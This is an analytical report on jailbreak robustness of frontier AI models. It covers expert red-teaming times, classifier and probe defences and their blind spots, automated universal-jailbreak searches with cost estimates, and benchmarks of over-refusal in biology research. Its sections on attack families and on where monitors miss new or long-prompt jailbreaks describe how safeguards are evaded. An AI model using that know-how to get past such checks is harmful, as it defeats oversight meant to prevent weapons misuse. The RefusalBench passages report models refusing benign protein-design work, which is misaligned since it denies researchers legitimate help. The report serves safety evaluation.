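As of late November 2026, AISI had not listed a second Trends Report or a newer timed biology test among its posts. The closest result is from spring 2026 and concerns cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

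### Strong protection for biology, weak protection elsewhere

Davies, who works at AISI, said in his talk that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Because the model and its developer were the same in both cases, the difference must come from something specific to biology, not from the model's general intelligence or the company's overall competence.

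Part of the explanation is that companies build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for only one category. That category may also be easier to defend. AISI notes that developers can block requests more freely when few people have a legitimate reason to make them. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, even within a well-defended category.

Protection also varies between companies. AISI's experts took very different amounts of time to break the safeguards of two recent frontier models on the same biological requests, and basic methods that anyone could find still worked on some systems.

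According to the summary of his talk, Davies said open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The ratio depends on which closed models are compared, since AISI found that open-weight models took about as long to break as the less well-defended closed ones. But open-weight models have a lasting disadvantage, because anyone with the weights can cheaply train the refusals away, and the developer can't repair a copy that someone else is running.

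Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that might still work after someone downloads a model. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well and selectively in open-weight protein models, though further training might undo it.

AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. A linear fit on the GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The competition was about AI agents and covered many kinds of harm, so this figure doesn't directly measure how long experts need to break biological safeguards. It is consistent with the five-hour and 10-minute results, where the same model was hard to break in one case and easy in the other. AISI concludes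 that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences, and that a more capable model can be easier to attack if a much weaker model is monitoring it.

### Anthropic's classifiers

AISI credits the progress in biology to added layers of safeguards, including better safety training, faster repair of known jailbreaks and real-time monitoring. Its example of monitoring is a system that Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They designed it to stop non-experts from getting a model's help through a long scientific process. Non-experts can't check the model's answers, and they need specific help, not just general knowledge, with most of the steps. A universal jailbreak would give them that help, so Sharma and colleagues set out to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer.

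The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to write example requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers vary these by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them. They then train two classifiers on the results. One screens what the user sends. The other follows the answer as the main model writes it and estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimises

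L = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + Σ (error in predicting y from the first t tokens)

where the sum runs over every position t in the answer, and y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not. The first term, weighted by λ, helps to limit overfitting. Because the second term rewards early warnings, the system can stop an answer partway through, before the user has received much of it.

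Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post accompanying the paper by Sharma and colleagues, counts 183 active participants over two months. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and cautiously reported "over 3,000".

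No participant got answers to all ten questions at even half the detail of an unprotected model. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best participant managed six. One entry first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it had benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered. The error was in the product around the classifier, which is a good reason to test the two together.

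Simon Willison reasonably objected on his weblog that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. Detailed answers to six of the ten questions would probably leave a novice stuck, but a trained person who lacks a single step might need only one answer. A test that counts only universal jailbreaks therefore measures how well the safeguards stop novices.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so those thousands of hours tested a system that Anthropic considered impractical. To test an improved version, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a difference that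 was not statistically significant. But the test was static, so although the prompts included attacks designed to get around classifiers, no attacker revised them after being blocked.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic put a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. The 339 participants spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case.

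This result is compatible with the earlier one, although it looks like a reversal. The 3/n bound for prompts without a failure also applies to hours without a break, if breaks occur at a constant rate. Finding no breaks in 3,000 hours is therefore consistent with a rate of one per 1,000 hours. The public challenge's rate was lower, at one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. Both exercises suggest that a crowd needs a very long time to break the safeguards, but neither can show that no jailbreak exists.

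Anthropic's 3,700 hours and AISI's seven hours measure different things. Anthropic added up the time of everyone who tried, including the 335 who didn't clear all the levels, while AISI reported the time of an expert who succeeded. The average participant in Anthropic's challenge spent about 11 hours. A specialist might break a system in seven hours even after a crowd had spent thousands of hours failing to, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's system was hundreds of times stronger than the one AISI broke.

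### Cheaper filters and unfamiliar inputs

Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of computation, so newer systems use lighter checks for most traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, in which lightweight classifiers screen all exchanges and pass only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. Some of the screening is done by probes, which are very small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity. The model produces that activity anyway, so reading it adds little computation.

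The new system uses one-fortieth as much computation as the researchers' own baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. By the calculation above, that result is consistent with about one break per 570 hours. This test was shorter than the one the 2025 prototype passed, so the main advance is that similar protection now seems practical.

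Google uses probes too. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested theirs on cyber misuse, not biology, but they studied a problem that any such filter faces. A probe learns from one kind of input and then meets others. The simplest version scores a prompt of n tokens as

score = (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the model's internal activity at token j and w is a set of learned weights. Because this is an average, a harmful passage barely affects the score of a very long prompt. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest.

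They trained the probes on short prompts and on conversations, then tested them on new examples of both and on three kinds of input absent from the training data. The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, for comparison.

| Test input | In training data? | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
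| Short attacks | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long prompts | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly written jailbreaks | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The better design almost eliminated the failure on long prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of the language model. It helped little with newly written jailbreaks, missing more than two in five. The paper's summary figure, a test error of 2.64%, obscures this because it weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting makes sense for a product with very few malicious users, but it means the figure can't be used to estimate security.

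Even the last row comes from a static test. Kramár and colleagues call its prompts "adaptive red teaming", but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one in a single try. They dropped a more elaborate version that revised its attempts because it did not do significantly better. They say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They also found that when the probe passed its least certain 8% of cases to the language model, the combined error was lower than that of either alone, though with wide error bars. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini.

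### Two answers from one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains refusal results for biology, results on a set of adversarial prompts, and a report on outside red-teamers. The first two sets of results can go in one table because OpenAI ran both tests on the models without their outer safeguards.

| Biology test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
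| Safe replies to severe requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Severe adversarial prompts refused | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |

In the first row, GPT-5.6 Sol appears to handle dangerous biology requests well, and Astra appears to do a little better. In the third row, Sol fails about nine times in ten. The subject matter is similar in both rows, and the only difference is the presence of an attacker in the third.

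The third row is also biased, in a different way. OpenAI used attacking models to write prompts aimed at earlier GPT models, which partly explains those models' low scores. It also inflates Astra's 98.2%, which measures resistance to attacks aimed at other models. Such attacks seldom worked in the replays by Jain and colleagues. Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which guards against memorised attacks but doesn't make the prompts better suited to attacking Astra. The improvement is surely real, but smaller than the jump from 10.3% to 98.2% suggests.

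In the expert test, four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra with its safeguards in place, using a special interface that showed them which stage had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to do the work. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no separate result for biology, and its account doesn't include how many people took part or how long they worked. The result would mean much less after an afternoon of attempts than after a thousand hours, and a reader of the card can't tell which is closer to the truth. The only figure for effort is for OpenAI's own automated red-teaming, part of which used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours.

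The refusal table doesn't settle how often Astra refuses, because testers differ on which requests it should refuse. When SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, sent its own list of requests to a version of Astra with safeguards, the system refused 82.9% of those SecureBio thought it should refuse. That is higher than the 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol but well below the 99.8% in the refusal table.

### What hours leave out

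Expert time is still a better measure of security than a refusal rate, because it is measured in hours of work, which matter to real attackers. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its specialists to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. But a novice doesn't have to develop anything if somebody else has published a working method. AISI's 10-minute result came from a public weakness that nobody had fixed. Anthropic's risk report treats publicly known universal jailbreaks as a separate threat. For those, the important time is how long they keep working, which AISI doesn't measure because it stops timing at the first success.

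Test conditions also shorten the measured times. Developers may show testers which layer blocked an attempt, as OpenAI did. In Anthropic's public challenge, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged for the whole week, though in normal use it could have repaired them once it noticed an attack.

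Bans could make an even bigger difference. Participants in the public challenge averaged about 80 chat interactions an hour, so seven hours of work at that pace would take about 570. If each interaction carried a hypothetical, independent 1% chance of losing the account, an attacker would have only a 0.3% chance of completing all 570 on one account. If the hypothetical ban rate were 0.1%, the attacker's chance would be 57%. The Astra card doesn't give OpenAI's actual ban rate, so readers can't calculate from it how much protection bans add beyond the hours of work required.

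AISI also warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because its measure of success doesn't capture whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

Expert hours may soon be the wrong unit for measuring the effort needed to break safeguards. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program does the searching, an expert's working time no longer reflects most of the effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates the cost to an attacker in dollars.

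## What an automated search spends to break four leading models

FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates the cost of finding one for either model at above roughly $14,200. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The estimates come from tests in June and July 2026, and all four companies have released newer models since.

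### One search, four models

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of these, such as role-play framings, can carry a harmful request on their own. The other 44 strengthen or disguise an attack, for example by encoding the text or adding a scripted follow-up message. The researchers rewrote published prompts instead of copying them, because developers patch against well-known wording. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks.

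A program drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The 360 harmful goals were divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The harmful purpose is fairly explicit in half of them. The other half, which outside experts reviewed, are technical requests with no stated intent, so a model can't refuse them just by reacting to alarming words.

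Each attack had to pass three rounds to count as universal for a model and domain. It had to succeed on at least half of eight requests from that domain, then on half of 24, and finally on 75% of all 72. Testing in stages saves money because most attacks fail the first round.

For comparison, Timm and colleagues also sent each request unmodified ten times and counted it as answered if any reply was harmful.

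| Model | Plain requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

A refusal benchmark made of these requests would have rated Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol as equals, but under attack Gemini had 249 universal jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol had none. The goals and judges were the same with and without the attack, so this is much cleaner evidence than Cisco's comparison of two different tests. The automatic judges missed about a quarter of the successes that human reviewers confirmed. At that rate, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so the true counts for Gemini and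 Grok are probably higher.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are simple averages:

cost = money spent on the random search / universal jailbreaks found

These figures imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The search found only 18 jailbreaks for Gemini, so chance alone could put its cost per jailbreak anywhere from about $180 to $440.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also model someone who tries random attacks one at a time, screens each on eight requests, and tests the survivors on 103 in total to be confident that they are universal. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

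cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (1/u) × r

where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of attacks that pass the screening, u is the average chance that an attack passes both tests, and r is a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 5% of attacks pass the screening, 1% pass both tests and r is 2. The attacker then pays about $128. Without the screening, every attack would need all 103 requests, and the bill would be about $1,030.

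The correction r is hard to justify. It raises the price when the successful attacks are similar, but a random draw is as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten unrelated attacks. Similarity matters later, when the developer starts patching, because one fix can stop all ten near-copies.

The table shows the modelled cost by domain, next to the share of plain requests that the company's service blocked before the model answered.

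| Domain | Grok 4.5, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

Both weak models withstood the attacks in biology, the one domain where their services blocked most plain requests. This fits AISI's finding that companies defend biology better than other subjects. But blocking plain requests is neither sufficient nor necessary for resisting attacks. Grok's service blocked 39% of the plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest domain to break. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every chemical attack, although OpenAI's service blocked hardly any of the plain chemical requests.

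The biology result also contradicts FAR.AI's publicity. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no jailbreak of Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

The choice of measure can reverse the order of the domains. The launch post calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, with a cost of $24 per jailbreak, calculated by dividing spending by jailbreaks found. For the modelled attacker, breaking Grok in cyber costs $206, the most of the four domains in which it broke. Timm and colleagues got the same ranking of models under every set of assumptions they tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any individual price.

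Neither calculation includes the cost of building the toolkit, the attacker's time or the risk of losing an account, and neither measures how useful the answers are. A draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, tries to account for both effort and usefulness. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores cyber jailbreaks from zero to three on ease of discovery, ease of deployment, range of uses and capability gain, and gives capability gain the most weight. A jailbreak scores zero on capability gain if existing models or tools already offer everything it gives an attacker. A very cheap jailbreak could therefore be rated lower than an expensive one.

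### What expert guidance adds

Timm and colleagues say that expert guidance produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. The count rose about sixfold for Grok and thirteenfold for Gemini, even though the expert wrote only half as many attacks. The share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks rose about twelvefold for Grok, from 6.3% to 77%, and nearly 26-fold for Gemini, from 1.8% to 46%.

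Someone with that red-teamer's knowledge would therefore need one or two tries, on average, to find an attack on Grok or Gemini that is universal in at least one domain. Most of the cost of random search comes from not knowing which techniques work.

The expert found no new kind of weakness. The ten combinations of these two models and five domains ranked in nearly the same order by success rate under random and expert attacks (Spearman's coefficient was 0.93). Random search is therefore a good way to locate weak domains without an expert, though it understates how weak they are. The effect of expert guidance on the two strong models is less clear, because every model received the same 500 attacks and nobody tailored any of them to Fable 5 or Sol.

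### Why "none found" is a lower bound

If 1,000 random attacks turn up no universal jailbreak, up to 0.3% of all such attacks could still be universal, by the 3/n bound. In a space of 100 million combinations, that is up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make it unlikely that there are that many, but they can't rule out a few.

By the same reasoning, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200, if one exists among attacks of this kind. The figure is the same for Fable 5 and Sol in all five domains, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, although the price of an attempt presumably differs between models. It evidently reflects the size of FAR.AI's search more than the strength of any one model.

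FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" also mixes its two measures, comparing an average of $58 with a bound from the modelled attacker. If both figures come from the modelled attacker, the gaps are still large, at least 139-fold for Grok in chemistry, 69-fold for Grok in cyber and 24-fold for Gemini in cyber.

The more important limit is that every attack was static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target because running them on so many goals would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can work best against the strongest models. AISI's experts, for example, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI's search found none.

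AISI had also had some success jailbreaking Fable 5. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies as saying that his team needed only a few hours in June to develop a jailbreak that got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task with tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

### A narrow jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

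On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

The order did not give specific reasons, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* attributes the order to a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem. The company then trained a new classifier that, according to The Decoder, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more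 often.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after this change. Anthropic's service blocked all 360 plain requests before the model answered. Part of Fable 5's strong result may therefore come from a classifier that also blocks ordinary programmers' work, and FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't measure those refusals. A count of universal jailbreaks would also have missed the technique that led to the suspension, because that technique was far too narrow to count as universal.

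### An adaptive search of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reports many successful attacks on Fable 5. Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used a toolkit called HackAgent, in which an uncensored open-weight model writes the attacks. The harmful goals numbered 7,826, in ten categories ranging from insults to cybersecurity. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, from five companies, found the answer harmful. (An earlier version used three judges, one of which agreed with nearly every success that the attack software reported.)

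Franco tested Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of attack, and later tested Fable 5.1 with two of them. The table gives attack success rates per harmful goal, except for static disguises, where each of a goal's six disguises counts as a separate attempt.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over many candidate prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
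| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The two iterative methods, tree search and repeated rewriting, produced 92% of the confirmed successes against Fable 5 and 76% of those against Opus 4.8. The rewriting attack covered only part of the list for both models.

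About half of the tree search's successes against Fable 5 came at its first step (247 of 477, a count that must include some the judges did not confirm). In a search of this kind, the attacker writes its first prompts before seeing any reply from the target, so it has no refusals to learn from yet. Those successes came from writing several prompts for one particular goal, which a fixed template can't do.

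*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that jailbreak studies are hard to compare because they make different assumptions about attackers, allow different numbers of queries and select results differently. Franco's successes and FAR.AI's zeros are compatible partly because Franco's strongest methods could write a new attack for each goal and revise it, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed. Franco's fixed disguises failed almost every time, much as FAR.AI's did.

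The studies also measure success differently. An attacker who writes a new prompt for each goal might break 8% of goals without finding one prompt that works on 75% of them. In Franco's tests on Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity goals and repeated rewriting on 18.5%, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the same model. For developers, Franco's measure should matter more when the attacker has a single harmful goal, and FAR.AI's when the attacker needs help with a long project.

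Subject matter explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Fable 5's failures clustered in areas such as misinformation, which FAR.AI did not test. Franco's tree search beat Fable 5 only four times across roughly 730 cybersecurity goals. Both studies found Fable 5 hard to break in cybersecurity, the domain they share.

Franco attributes most of Fable 5's lead against this attack to a higher refusal rate. Fable 5 returned some text in only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, tree search succeeded about equally often, 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. The attack's lower overall success rate against Fable 5 still matters, because an attacker who gets an empty reply has failed, but the comparison is a good reason to ask how many harmless requests the model also refuses.

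Fable 5.1 shows why a good result for one version shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next. Over the two attack families that all three models faced, the attack success rate was 8.19% against Fable 5.1, three times the 2.72% against Fable 5. A newer attacking model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference. But the change of attacker is unlikely to explain why persuasion became 18 times as successful while tree search on child-safety goals became about half as successful.

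### A floor built from known attacks

Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a model's safeguards should prevent any known or easily found version of the catalogued attacks from reliably getting practical help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues limit the standard to attacks that some developers already stop with publicly described defences, so a company can't reasonably claim that the problem is unsolved.

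The standard is much more informative about models that fail it. Someone with modest skill can break a model that fails today, whereas a pass shows only that one class of attack didn't work reliably. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, an attack that worked on 53 of 72 requests in a domain would not count as universal, so a model could be vulnerable to hundreds of such attacks and still be listed as having zero universal ones.

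If attackers go from one company to the next until a model helps them, they only have to pay to break the cheapest capable model, so raising Grok's cost from $58 would do more good than raising Fable 5's further. F5, a company that sells application security, also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its own security ranking in August, when both were new entries (F5, 2026), so the gap doesn't depend only on FAR.AI's choice of attacks.

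The danger is that developers will train on the catalogue. Timm and colleagues encourage a version of this by suggesting that companies generate millions of combinations as data for improving safeguards. They also gave the companies an unredacted report before publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release. Some companies may therefore know its methods better than others.

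No developer can train on all 100 million combinations, but they are built from the same 67 parts, which a model or classifier could learn to recognise. MetaSecAlign, the defence trained on template attacks, learned to do this, but an adaptive search still beat it almost every time.

Some of this overfitting is harmless for a minimum standard. The standard is meant to hinder people who can only copy public techniques, and it would do that if every company trained its models until those techniques stopped working. Overfitting is a bigger problem for the leaderboard, which ranks models and estimates the cost of breaking them. A company could raise its model's estimated cost from $278 to over $14,200 by training against the catalogue, while the cost to an attacker who uses anything else barely changed. FAR.AI has kept some attacks back and plans to revise the standard, but a rise in a model's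 estimated cost will be hard to interpret unless the new test includes techniques its developer has never seen.

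## Refusal in biology and chemistry, where one question can serve research or misuse

A company can make its model look safer by having it refuse nearly every question on a dangerous subject. In biology and chemistry this stops legitimate work, because someone developing a treatment for a toxin may ask much the same questions as someone who wants to use the toxin to harm people. A high refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, since a model that refuses nearly all biology questions would also have one.

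### The same task at three levels of risk

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote the 141 prompts in *RefusalBench* to tell these explanations apart. The prompts come in 47 sets of three. Those in a set ask for the same kind of protein-design work, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, but each has a different target. The target in the benign prompt is a human protein. The target in the borderline prompt comes from a pathogen that laboratories handle under high containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The target in the dual-use prompt is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly regulated organisms.

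In May 2026 the researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, and three judge models classified the replies. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi would rank first by refusal rate, but it refused 91.5% of the benign prompts, almost the same share as of the dual-use ones.

Youden's J, a measure borrowed from medical testing, exposes this:

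J = refusal rate on risky prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

A hypothetical model that refuses 95% of risky prompts and 90% of benign ones scores 0.05. Another that refuses 80% of risky prompts and 5% of benign ones scores 0.75. A model that refuses either everything or nothing scores 0. In the table, the risky prompts are the dual-use ones.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | All prompts refused | J |
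|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

xAI's Grok 4.20 discriminated best of all 19 models, though it came only seventh by overall refusal rate. That doesn't automatically make it the best choice. J treats a percentage point of answered risky prompts as exactly as bad as a percentage point of refused benign ones, and a developer who fears that a single answer could contribute to an epidemic would weight them very differently.

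It is also debatable whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts at all, since they come from legitimate research. A protein that binds a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote or a detector. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 further prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no defensive purpose. When these replace the dual-use prompts as the risky set, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922. It is therefore an excellent discriminator if one wants it to help with dual-use research, but a poor one if one wants it to refuse. Grok ranks first with either set. Three models, including Llama, refused the harmful prompts in only one of 75 trials.

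### Why Claude Opus 4.7 scored worse than its predecessors

Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It refused 23 prompts that both earlier versions had usually answered, and 21 of these were benign. Opus 4.7 didn't usually answer any prompt that the earlier versions had usually refused.

Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration, not an improvement in safety. They are clearly right about the cost to researchers. But the older versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so the benchmark could not have recorded an improvement. Wider blocking may or may not have made Opus 4.7 harder to jailbreak. Finding out would require testing it against attackers, which RefusalBench doesn't do. Its prompts are single, openly worded research requests, and nobody rewords them after a refusal. The benchmark therefore can't show how well any of the 19 models,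 including Grok, would resist deliberate misuse.

Many of Claude's refusals probably came from a filter around the model. All of the Claude models' refusals of the 15 harmful prompts were filter blocks, and in the main test 99.8% of their refusals carried the same reason code. Refusals depended on the type of task as well as the target. When the target was a harmless human protein, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. They refused every request to make a protein more stable, although only three sets of prompts tested this.

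Refusals are especially disruptive in automated research, where a program may call a model at each step and stop if one call fails. If a model had an independent one-in-three chance of refusing each of five steps, only 13% of runs would finish.

### Models that hedge and still help

Refusal rates also don't show how often models give partial answers. Weidener and colleagues call a reply partial compliance if it addresses the task but leaves out substantive parts and adds caveats. Of the 18 frontier models (every model tested except Llama, which served as a comparison), nine refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly complied with at least 10% of them.

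Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest example of a low refusal rate making full answers seem more common than they were. It refused 17.0% of dual-use prompts, but fully answered only 16.2% and partly answered 64.3%. DeepSeek R1 refused none and partly complied with 36.2%.

Nobody graded how much these partial answers revealed. According to Weidener and colleagues, they could be anything from a complete protocol with a disclaimer to harmless information on a related subject. A complete protocol would be a failure even with the disclaimer. Harmless related information is close to what OpenAI's newer training method rewards, which is being as helpful as safely possible. Counting all partial answers as failures would be as misleading as counting them all as safe.

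Even the refusal rates depend on how refusal is defined. The paper's methods section counts direct refusals and empty or off-topic replies, while its results count direct refusals and deflections. Under the methods section's definition, Gemini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts would drop from 17.0% to 9.0%, and Grok's would stay at 81.7%.

### Grading the content of the answer

*FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, grades partial answers on what they contain. Experienced red-teamers wrote its adversarial prompts, which cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, terrorism, and crime. Scale AI has made 500 of them public and keeps about as many private.

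Each adversarial prompt is paired with a benign one on a similar subject. A request for a plan to repeat a crime, for example, might be paired with a request for the crime's history. Each adversarial prompt also has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply contains particular harmful information. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answer each question, and the majority answer counts. The reply's risk score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", so two out of five gives a score of 40. The tested model's average risk score is the mean across all adversarial prompts, and its over-refusal score is the share of benign prompts it refused.

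A half-complete answer can therefore get half the risk score, whereas in a refusal rate it would count as either a success or a failure. But all the questions count equally, so a reply that supplies the one step an attacker lacked can score the same as one that repeats a well-known fact.

These scores come from the leaderboard, Scale AI's *Fortress*.

| Model | Average risk score (0 to 100) | Benign prompts refused |
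|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 61.68 | 1.58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Safer models tended to refuse more benign prompts, but the tradeoff varied a lot. OpenAI's o3 had a risk score nearly as low as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's but refused about a third as many benign prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 refused similarly few benign prompts, but Gemini's risk score was two and a half times as high.

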